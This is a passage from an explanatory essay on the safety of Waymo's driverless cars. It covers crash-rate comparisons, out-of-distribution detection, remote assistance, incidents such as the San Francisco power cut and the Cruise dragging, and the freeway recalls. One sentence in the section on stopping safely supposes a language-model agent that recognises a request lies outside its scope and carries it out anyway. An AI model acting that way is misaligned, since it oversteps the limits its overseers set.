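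### The crash record of Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo publishes regular comparisons between its driverless cars and human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026, with about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. It includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

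| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Waymo rate per million miles, with 95% interval | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts, the same method Waymo uses for its crash rates. Even with only about three serious crashes, the upper end of the interval is far below the human rate, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The intervals don't account for mistakes in choosing the human benchmark.

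Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Crash rates vary within a city, so it gave more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It counted vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. Nationally, human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles are involved in one. The vehicle rate is the fair one to use, even though it makes Waymo look better, because Waymo's own rate also counts each of its cars that is in a crash.

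For injuries, Waymo also raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it compares Waymo with current traffic and not with a careful, sober driver in a new car.

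The comparison covers surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare separately, and it is unclear whether its headline total of 271.3 million miles includes them. If it does, the crash rates probably look slightly better than they should, because freeways tend to have fewer crashes per mile. Either way, the record provides no good evidence about freeways, which Waymo had to leave twice in 2026.

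Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by type of crash. For crashes with any reported injury, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 collisions with another vehicle at an intersection, against Waymo's 15. They would have had 72 crashes involving no other road user, against 2, and 93 crashes with pedestrians, against 7. The advantage was much smaller in rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 against an expected 169. Other drivers may have caused many of these by hitting a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo could only partly prevent by driving better.

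Waymo's own researchers developed these methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction in intersection crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier paper by Kusano's team, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer of all the crashes that police would record. The 2026 study itself uses every company's crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and compares the mix of crash types instead of the rates, so it does not depend on mileage figures. Consistent with Waymo's findings, it found that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

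#### Checks from outside the company

The best independent check comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates and any incident in which the automation was off. They then judged whether an ordinary person would have reported each crash to the police. They assumed that a person would if an airbag opened, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

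IIHS found that over about 50 million miles, driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had in the same places. The researchers had to use their judgment about which crashes to count, but they would have had to exclude about 136 driverless Waymo crashes by mistake, more than twice the number they kept, to account for the whole difference. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo now reports, although the periods and methods differ.

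The results varied more from city to city. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Some of that gap must come from counting different outcomes, since the advantage seems smaller for minor crashes. Still, the gap is a good reason not to apply one percentage to every city and type of crash.

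Even this check relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Other companies do not publish theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The best evidence for driverless cars therefore comes from the company most willing to release its numbers, and other fleets may be less safe.

Insurance claims data don't depend on which crashes people report to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles in four cities with those for human drivers generally. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

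#### Restriction or skill

All of these comparisons measure the combined effect of Waymo's cars, restrictions and support staff. None of them compares the same cars with and without the restrictions, so they can't show how much of the safety comes from the restrictions. But the human benchmark covers the same cities and roads, in mostly the same weather, so the restrictions can't be the whole explanation.

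Early data from San Francisco support the same conclusion. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared the driverless cars that Waymo and Cruise operated in the city. Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers over about a million miles, while Cruise's crashed far more often over about three-quarters of a million. The distances are short, and the two companies did not drive exactly the same streets at the same hours. Still, both had approved domains in the same city and only Waymo had a good crash rate, so restricting the cars to a city was not enough to make them safe.

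The record does support a more limited claim for restriction. Waymo built a car that crashed less than people do in these cities without first having to build one that could drive anywhere. It could postpone driving in snow and leave freeways until late, and the resulting service still seems to have prevented hundreds of injury crashes.

### What a low average leaves open

A low crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles is strong evidence that a car handles the ordinary hazards of its domain. These include some hazards that seem unusual to one driver but that a fleet meets often. Waymo notes that its cars regularly encounter people stepping out from behind parked vehicles and drivers running red lights, and argues that its crash rate could not be so low if the cars handled these hazards badly. That argument is sound for hazards that occur every few thousand miles.

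Waymo's safety record is much weaker evidence about rare situations. Suppose a situation comes up once in 10 million miles. Waymo's cars would have met it about 27 times. Even if they had handled it perfectly every time, by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 27, or 11% per encounter. If the cars injured somebody in one of every ten such encounters, the company's injury rate would rise by only 0.01 per million miles, which is too little to detect in an average of 0.67.

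The average does limit how bad the whole tail can be. If there were a thousand such kinds, each with a one-in-ten chance of an injury, they would add 10 injury crashes per million miles, which Waymo's record rules out. The present rate is consistent with at most about 67, and that assumes nothing else ever caused an injury. So anyone who thinks the tail contains many dangers has to explain why they have not shown up. Most surprises may end in a stopped car instead of a collision, or the worst ones may be too rare to have happened yet. Koopman compares this to a lottery in which a million tickets would probably not include a grand prize.

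Crash rates also leave out bad driving that seldom leads to a crash. For example, Tech Brew (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses, which are too common to be part of the tail. Waymo's cities also get hardly any snow, so neither its record nor its benchmark contains evidence about driving in snow.

The calculations above treat trips as independent, but some events affect many cars at once. A power cut in downtown San Francisco one December stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars and blocked traffic across the city, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. A Good–Turing count would treat the power cut as one kind of situation, and a crash count would include only the stalled cars that somebody hit. Neither would capture the harm caused by so many cars stopping on the same evening, such as an ambulance stuck behind them. A fleet twice as large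 would have left about twice as many cars in the road.

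## How a system recognises the limits of its domain and stops

To stay within its domain, a driverless car plans a route inside the permitted area, compares measurable conditions such as wind with their limits, and checks for anything unlike its training data. If these checks indicate that the car has left its domain or soon will, it needs a fallback, which usually ends with the car stopped. Engineers can make the first two steps very reliable because they know exactly what to check. The third step relies on learned software to estimate whether a situation is unfamiliar, because engineers can't specify every such situation in advance.

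### Planning a route inside the boundary

A route planner treats the map as a network of short road segments. Each segment has a number, such as its expected travel time, and the planner searches for the path between two addresses with the lowest total. To enforce a geofence, engineers can delete every segment outside the boundary before the search begins, so no route can cross it. They can keep cars off freeways the same way, by deleting the freeway segments.

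Software can test whether an address is inside the boundary by drawing a straight line outward from it in any direction and counting how many times the line crosses the boundary. The address is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The method works for a boundary of any shape and doesn't depend on anything the car has learned. Engineers can check every segment on the map before any car uses it.

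Geofences can still fail if the map is out of date or the car misjudges its position. Engineers can allow for a position error of a metre by drawing the boundary a few metres inside the true limit. Closed roads are harder to handle. If the police close the only permitted street and the detour runs outside the boundary, the planner finds no route and the car is stuck, even if it could have driven the detour safely. San Francisco officials also expect Waymo to respect temporary geofences around emergency scenes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, but these work only after someone has drawn them and sent them to the cars.

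### Conditions a sensor can measure

Simple sensor checks are enough for many physical limits. Ryan and McDermid (2024) accept this in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper otherwise sceptical of written domains. Suppose the port truck described earlier may not drive in wind above 14 metres per second. If its gauge can be wrong by 1 metre per second, the engineers can make the truck stop when the gauge reads 13. They can also fit three gauges and use the middle reading, so that one broken gauge can't make the result badly wrong.

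Other conditions are harder to measure. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) considers automated trucks that drive between depots, and breaks the claim that a truck can leave its domain safely into three parts. The truck must classify the conditions correctly, conclude from them that it has left the domain, and respond with a safe manoeuvre. If it mistakes heavy snow for light snow, it will keep driving even if the other two parts work perfectly. The paper suggests tracking how often trucks miss snowfall in service. A truck that judges snow from camera images relies on learned software, even though "snowfall" looks like a simple checklist entry.

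A monitor can also give early warning. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes systems that detect when conditions are approaching a limit and restrict the vehicle before its driving becomes unsafe. For example, the truck could slow down when the wind reaches 11 metres per second and head for shelter at 12, instead of continuing until it has to stop on the link road.

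### Inputs unlike the training data

A car might pass every check on its list and still meet something it was not trained to handle. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to detect this. They estimate how unfamiliar each input is and raise an alarm if the estimate passes a threshold.

One family of detectors uses the system's own confidence. Suppose a neural network sorts objects into cars, cyclists and pedestrians. For an image $x$ it produces a number $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The confidence score is the largest probability:

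$$C(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the three numbers are 6, 2 and 1, softmax gives "car" a probability of 98%. A low top probability suggests an unfamiliar object, but a high one doesn't show that the object is familiar. The numbers 1, −3 and −4 also give 98%, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The probabilities have to add up to one, so the network may give one class a high probability even when it has found little evidence for any of them.

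A related detector, the energy score, avoids this particular problem by keeping the overall size of the numbers:

$$E(x)=-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The energy score is −6.02 in the first case and −1.02 in the second, and a higher score indicates a less familiar input. But a network can produce large numbers for an object it has never seen, and then the energy score fails too.

Another family measures distance from the training data. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features, written $\phi(x)$. Engineers calculate the average features $\mu_k$ for each class, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how much the features usually vary. The distance to the nearest class is then

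$$D(x)=\min_k \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_k)}.$$

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averages 10 for cars with a standard deviation of 2, an object that scores 16 is three standard deviations away. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest individual training examples. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, cites both energy and distance detectors.

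Distance helps only if the features capture the relevant difference. A network that has learned only to tell road from pavement may give a flooded road almost the same features as a wet one, so the distance will be small. Because the detector relies on the network's features, it can miss the same differences the network misses. A map boundary avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on those features.

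#### Recent results

Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a detector that watches for lasting changes over time instead of judging each input separately. The classical version of this method keeps a running total,

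$$S_t=\max\left(0,\; S_{t-1}+\log\frac{g(x_t)}{f(x_t)}\right),$$

where $f$ gives the probability of an observation under familiar conditions and $g$ its probability after the change. The total climbs while the observations fit the changed conditions better, and an alarm sounds when it passes a threshold.

Engineers rarely know in advance the unfamiliar conditions that $g$ describes. With full knowledge of the change, the detector had an AUROC of 0.95 and took 8.2 time steps to respond. Without it, the AUROC fell to 0.895 and the delay rose to 12.4 steps, though the false alarm rate stayed stable. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 30 mph would travel about 17 metres in the 12.4 steps before the alarm.

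A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise many false alarms. Another common measure is the share of familiar inputs that set off a false alarm when engineers set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in reinforcement learning, explains that a perfect detector scores 0 on this measure and a useless one about 0.95. If a detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to false alarms on about 25% of familiar inputs, and 0.895 to about 45%. Catching 99% of unfamiliar inputs with false alarms on 1% of familiar ones would need an AUROC of about 0.9995. These conversions are rough because real scores may not follow such curves.

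### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has a detector that good. One trip in 10,000 takes a car out of its domain, and the detector catches 99% of these exits and raises a false alarm on 1% of all other trips. A million trips would then give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain exit | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No domain exit | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The share of alarms that are real is

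$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. The detector is right 99% of the time on both kinds of trip, but there are so many ordinary trips that their false alarms swamp the real ones. Reducing the number of exits makes the alarms even less informative. If better planning halved the exits, there would be half as many real alarms and just as many false ones.

One false alarm per 100 trips is also a demanding target for a detector that runs continuously. A car that checks its surroundings ten times a second makes 9,000 checks on a 15-minute trip. To meet the target, it can raise only about one false alarm in 900,000 checks.

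Engineers could raise the threshold to cut false alarms to 0.1% of trips, or about 1,000. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the detector would then miss 6 exits instead of 1. Adding a second detector could help more. If both had the original error rates and made independent mistakes, requiring them to agree would leave 98 real alarms and only about 100 false ones. However, two detectors trained on the same data will probably make many of the same mistakes.

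A fleet making half a million trips a week, roughly Waymo's volume, would complete a million trips in two weeks. The imaginary detector would raise about 720 alarms a day, 7 of them real. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If they shared these alarms equally around the clock, each would handle three or four per eight-hour shift and see a real one about once in 30 shifts.

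That is a light workload on an average day. The greater danger may be that people who see a hundred false alarms for every real one come to expect the next to be false. The alarms may also arrive all at once, which the daily average does not show.

### Deciding when to stop

Whether a car should stop at every alarm depends on how much harm a needless stop does. With 101 false alarms for each real one, stopping every time is worthwhile only if a stop at a real exit prevents more than 101 times as much harm as a needless stop causes. That might be true on an empty side street, where a needless stop delays a passenger by a minute. It is less likely on a freeway, where stopping in a lane could cause a crash.

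The car also needs a rule for how long a problem must last before it counts. Ryan and McDermid ask whether a system could tolerate a single brief departure from its domain, or even fairly frequent ones. Waiting to see whether an alarm lasts two seconds would filter out many glitches, but a car at 30 mph would travel 27 metres in that time.

Because stopping has these drawbacks, engineers often use milder responses. A car might slow down, leave more space or ask a person for help. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* argues against describing a vehicle after a fault as simply working or not working, since it can often continue safely with reduced abilities.

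### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

If the car can't continue its trip, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that ends a fallback. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) notes that this often involves controlled braking. The term "minimal risk" is misleading because, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the SAE standard requires a stable stop that reduces crash risk, not the least risky outcome available.

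In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as Level 4. He argues that a car waiting for remote help is properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably only Level 3.

#### How remote assistance works

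In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice. Waymo described its version in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained in a 2026 inquiry. Staff don't watch the cars continuously. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a query to the next available person, who usually answers within seconds. The car's software can use or reject the answer. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the ambiguity before anyone replies.

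Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. Motional's staff can approve a car's plan or suggest another path, and its cars stop by themselves if they lose the connection. Tesla's staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, though it told the senator it had used the tool only in training.

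None of the seven companies in the inquiry would disclose how often its remote staff help its cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of the cars' good record depends on remote staff or how close they are to being overloaded.

#### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut mentioned earlier happened on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car requested confirmation from remote staff and waited for the answer before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller.

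Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. (The city's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably counts stops instead of cars.) Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and after more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

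The rest needed someone to retrieve the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 people each answer two requests for help a minute, or 140 in total. If cars send 100 requests a minute, almost none wait long. If they send 160, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach the front. The stalled cars can also block others, which then need help too. Staffing that works well on an ordinary day can therefore fail within minutes when many cars need help with the same problem at once.

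Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since the cars usually recognised the dark signals and could cross them. Smith suspects the company may also have managed its queue of requests badly, though he says he is speculating. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote operations.

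Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there attribute dark signals to the outage and send fewer requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less in an event that nobody has thought to mark on the map, or one that also cut the cars' wireless connections.

#### A wrong answer near a school bus

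In the next case, the car got a prompt but wrong answer. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

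All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The claim is easier to believe when a remote worker suggests a path through a cyclist, because the car can see the cyclist and refuse. In Austin, the worker was answering a question the car had sent because it was unsure about the bus. To reject the answer, the car would have had to give its own reading of the bus more weight than the human's.

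It could have combined the two instead. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.99}\approx 8\%.$$

That is far too high for driving past children, so the car should stay put and ask someone else. The calculation requires a good estimate of the car's own uncertainty, as does an out-of-distribution detector. A company could avoid the problem more crudely by requiring two people to agree before a car passes any bus it has stopped for. This rule would have delayed the empty car in Austin very little, but it would add to the queue during a power cut.

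#### The Cruise pull-over

The most serious case involved no remote advice. At about 9:30 pm on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but ran her over. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

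| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car's software misreads the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the software into a restricted mode, and the car slows |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

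The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). Koopman notes that it might have gone as far as 100 feet if wheel slip hadn't stopped it. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, partly because Cruise had not disclosed at their first meeting that the car moved again after it first stopped.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling over and staying still, based on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. Pulling over was the right choice after many minor side impacts because it cleared the road. In the collision that prompted the recall, the software misidentified the type of collision and pulled over when it should have stayed still. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury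 could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would cover that distance in two and a half weeks to six months.

Koopman thinks the car should have waited for remote staff before moving, and should have stayed still until it knew where every nearby pedestrian was, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that public anger about robotaxis blocking streets may have pushed Cruise to get its cars moving again quickly. A Waymo car did wait after striking a child in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, it stopped in its lane, and a remote worker called the emergency services before directing it to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

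Staying put was right in Santa Monica and would have been right for the Cruise car, but during the power cut it blocked ambulances and fire crews. No single manoeuvre is safe in all these cases, so a car can't rely on a fixed rule to stop where it is or to pull over. It needs enough information about what has happened to choose between the two.

### Whether a learned component can know its own domain

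Ryan and McDermid argue that a written domain is a poor guide to what a learned component can handle, because people write it in terms of roads, weather and pedestrians while the component works with arrays of numbers. A human operator shares the designers' understanding of where a machine should work and can notice when it has left that domain. A machine-learning component lacks this understanding of its context. It may cope well with fog, which people find difficult, and fail on something no person would think to list. Ryan and McDermid give the example of an image-recognition program that labelled a picture of street art on a building as a bus.

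They also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. The software kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path as it did so. They think that defining a tighter domain, testing more rare cases and adding training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may give engineers false confidence.

Ryan and McDermid propose starting with the human description, using it to design the component, and then probing the trained component to find the conditions in which it actually works. Engineers could build detectors for the gaps or protect against them elsewhere in the vehicle. They would retrain the component only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it. Ryan and McDermid say they don't know how feasible this is, because someone would have to translate the component's internal numbers into conditions that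 a safety engineer can use, and each round of retraining might move the gaps.

Some engineers answer that a car can be safe without understanding what it sees, if it has checks that don't depend on recognition. The Cruise crash gives this some support. Just before impact, the car was no longer tracking the pedestrian as a pedestrian, but it braked because something was in the space ahead. The wheel-slip check later cut the dragging short without identifying the cause. Both checks reduced the harm but acted late. Koopman reports that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

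Another answer is to measure how often the component fails, regardless of what it understands. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, for example, proposes tracking cases where a system fails to detect snowfall. Waymo's low crash rate supports this approach for ordinary city driving, but not for conditions too rare to affect the average.

Ryan and McDermid seem right that a component's written domain can differ from its real one, though their short paper contains no experiment to show how large the difference usually is. Whether the component understands its surroundings may matter less than they suggest. A component that understood them in some deeper sense could still have gaps between the two domains that nobody had found, and engineers would still need to find those gaps before they affected cars on the road.

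### What stopping safely demands of the system

Restricting the domain simplifies normal driving much more than it simplifies the fallback, which has to work outside that domain. Suppose a company allows its cars to drive only on dry roads. If rain starts halfway through a trip, the car still has to stop safely on a wet road, so its engineers have to design the stopping manoeuvre for a wider range of conditions than normal driving. This is often feasible, because pulling over is simpler than finishing a trip, but the car still needs some abilities that the restriction was supposed to make unnecessary.

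The car also has to act when it detects that it may have reached the limits of its domain. In April 2026, a Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected that the water ahead might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in, according to the HeadTopics press summary *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. A better detector would not have fixed that, because the car had already detected the possible danger. A language-model agent would have the same fault if it recognised that a request was outside its scope and carried it out anyway.

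Engineers can sometimes replace the learned software's decision about when to stop with a fixed rule, such as requiring a truck to stop when the wind passes 13 metres per second. Such a rule works well when the measurement is reliable. If only 1% of alarms are real, stopping for every alarm would cause thousands of needless stops, some in front of ambulances. With alarms that unreliable, the system has to weigh the chance that something is wrong against the effects of stopping in that particular place. Restricting the domain may make these decisions rarer, but the system still has to make them well.

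## What happens when the domain is widened

A company that widens its domain sends its cars into the conditions it knows least about. It can reduce the risk by expanding in stages, with somebody ready to step in. Waymo did much of this before it opened freeways to the public in November 2025, but its cars still drove into closed construction zones the following spring, and again in the autumn after a software fix.

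### Widening in stages

Expansion usually starts with a trained driver at the wheel. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to map the streets of a German city and run tests there with specialist drivers. A driver can correct many mistakes before anyone gets hurt, which lowers $h(s)$ while the car drives in real traffic. But each time the driver takes over, the engineers can't see whether the car would have recovered by itself, so they have to estimate this, often in simulation.

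Next the company removes the driver, and the car has to handle its own fallback. The first passengers are often employees and invited guests. Before its public launch, Waymo logged millions of freeway miles in tests with such passengers and used closed courses and simulation to prepare for rare events, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. After that the company can admit a small number of public riders, as Waymo did in San Antonio at the start of 2026 (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026). If the limited service goes well, the company adds riders and streets.

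Each stage reveals only the failures that are common enough to turn up in it. By the rule of three, a stage of $n$ miles without a failure is still compatible with a rate of $3/n$ per mile. If the next stage is $k$ times as long, the company could expect as many as

$$\frac{3}{n}\times kn = 3k$$

failures in it. After a flawless pilot, a service that covers twice the distance might have 6 failures, and one that covers a hundred times the distance might have 300. These are upper limits, and the true number could be close to zero. Still, they are a good reason to grow gradually, even after a perfect pilot. They also assume that the new miles resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when a company adds a new kind of road.

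### How California ties permits to a domain

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A deployment permit covers only the domain described in the company's application, so the company needs new approval to operate outside it. The Public Utilities Commission has its own series of programmes for carrying passengers. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* refers to pilots with and without a driver and to a deployment programme.

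A single expansion can take most of a year to get through both the DMV and the commission. The DMV approved Waymo's larger domain on November 21, 2025. Waymo then sent the commission an updated safety plan, which Huneycutt approved on August 14, 2026, along with the company's new Ojai vehicle. This allowed Waymo to expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to add Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz (2026), *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In late October, the company added nearly 250 square miles of service within a week across the Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

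The state can also use a permit to narrow what a company does. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on November 11, 2026. So when the woman crossed San Francisco on November 20, both the law and Waymo's own pause kept the car off freeways.

The cars that drove into construction zones had not left their approved domain, because a freeway with a closed lane is still a freeway. The DMV could have permitted freeways "except active construction zones", but a car would have to recognise a construction zone to obey such a permit.

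### Why evidence from city streets does not cover freeways

Suppose a company's cars have driven 100 million miles without a failure, 2 million of those miles were on freeways, and 1% of the freeway miles were in construction zones. The rule of three gives a very different upper limit on the failure rate for each part of the record.

| Conditions | Miles without a failure | Highest rate compatible with the record, per 100 million miles |
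|---|---|---|
| All roads | 100 million | 3 |
| City streets | 98 million | 3.1 |
| Freeways | 2 million | 150 |
| Freeway construction zones | 20,000 | 15,000 |

The overall limit of 3 is correct for a fleet that keeps driving 2% of its miles on freeways. If the company raises the share to 30%, the limit no longer applies. In the worst case all the risk is on freeways, and the fleet could have

$$0.30\times150 = 45$$

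failures per 100 million miles. The limit has risen fifteenfold although the cars and their record are the same. This is a distribution shift that the company has created itself.

The obvious objection is that a car doesn't start again from nothing when it joins a freeway. It has the same brakes and sensors and much of the same software, so good driving in the city ought to count for something. Suppose engineers can show that the freeway failure rate is at most ten times the city rate, and call the city rate $c$ per million miles. The whole record allows at most about 3 expected failures, so

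$$98c + 2(10c) = 3, \quad\text{which gives}\quad c\approx0.025.$$

The upper limit on the freeway rate then falls from 150 to about 25 per 100 million miles. All of that improvement comes from the assumption about the factor of ten, which the company has to justify with engineering evidence because the mileage alone doesn't support it. The justification would also have to hold for construction zones, where city streets and freeways differ in their signs, traffic speed and the time left to react.

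### The freeway recalls

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said at the time that freeway driving is "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human driver as a backup, eWeek reported.

The first entries that Waymo reported happened in Phoenix. In a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, Waymo said that one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone on April 11, 2026, and that five more such entries followed on April 19 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have put them on the cars' maps beforehand. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until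 the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

Waymo had either lifted these restrictions within a month or never applied them to the Bay Area. On May 18, seven of its cars there drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better cameras would not correct the second problem, because it is a mistake of priorities.

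The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8 Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, which were all the ones able to drive on freeways without a driver. It began installing new software on June 16, began returning to freeways on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29. (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July, perhaps because the company reopened freeways gradually.)

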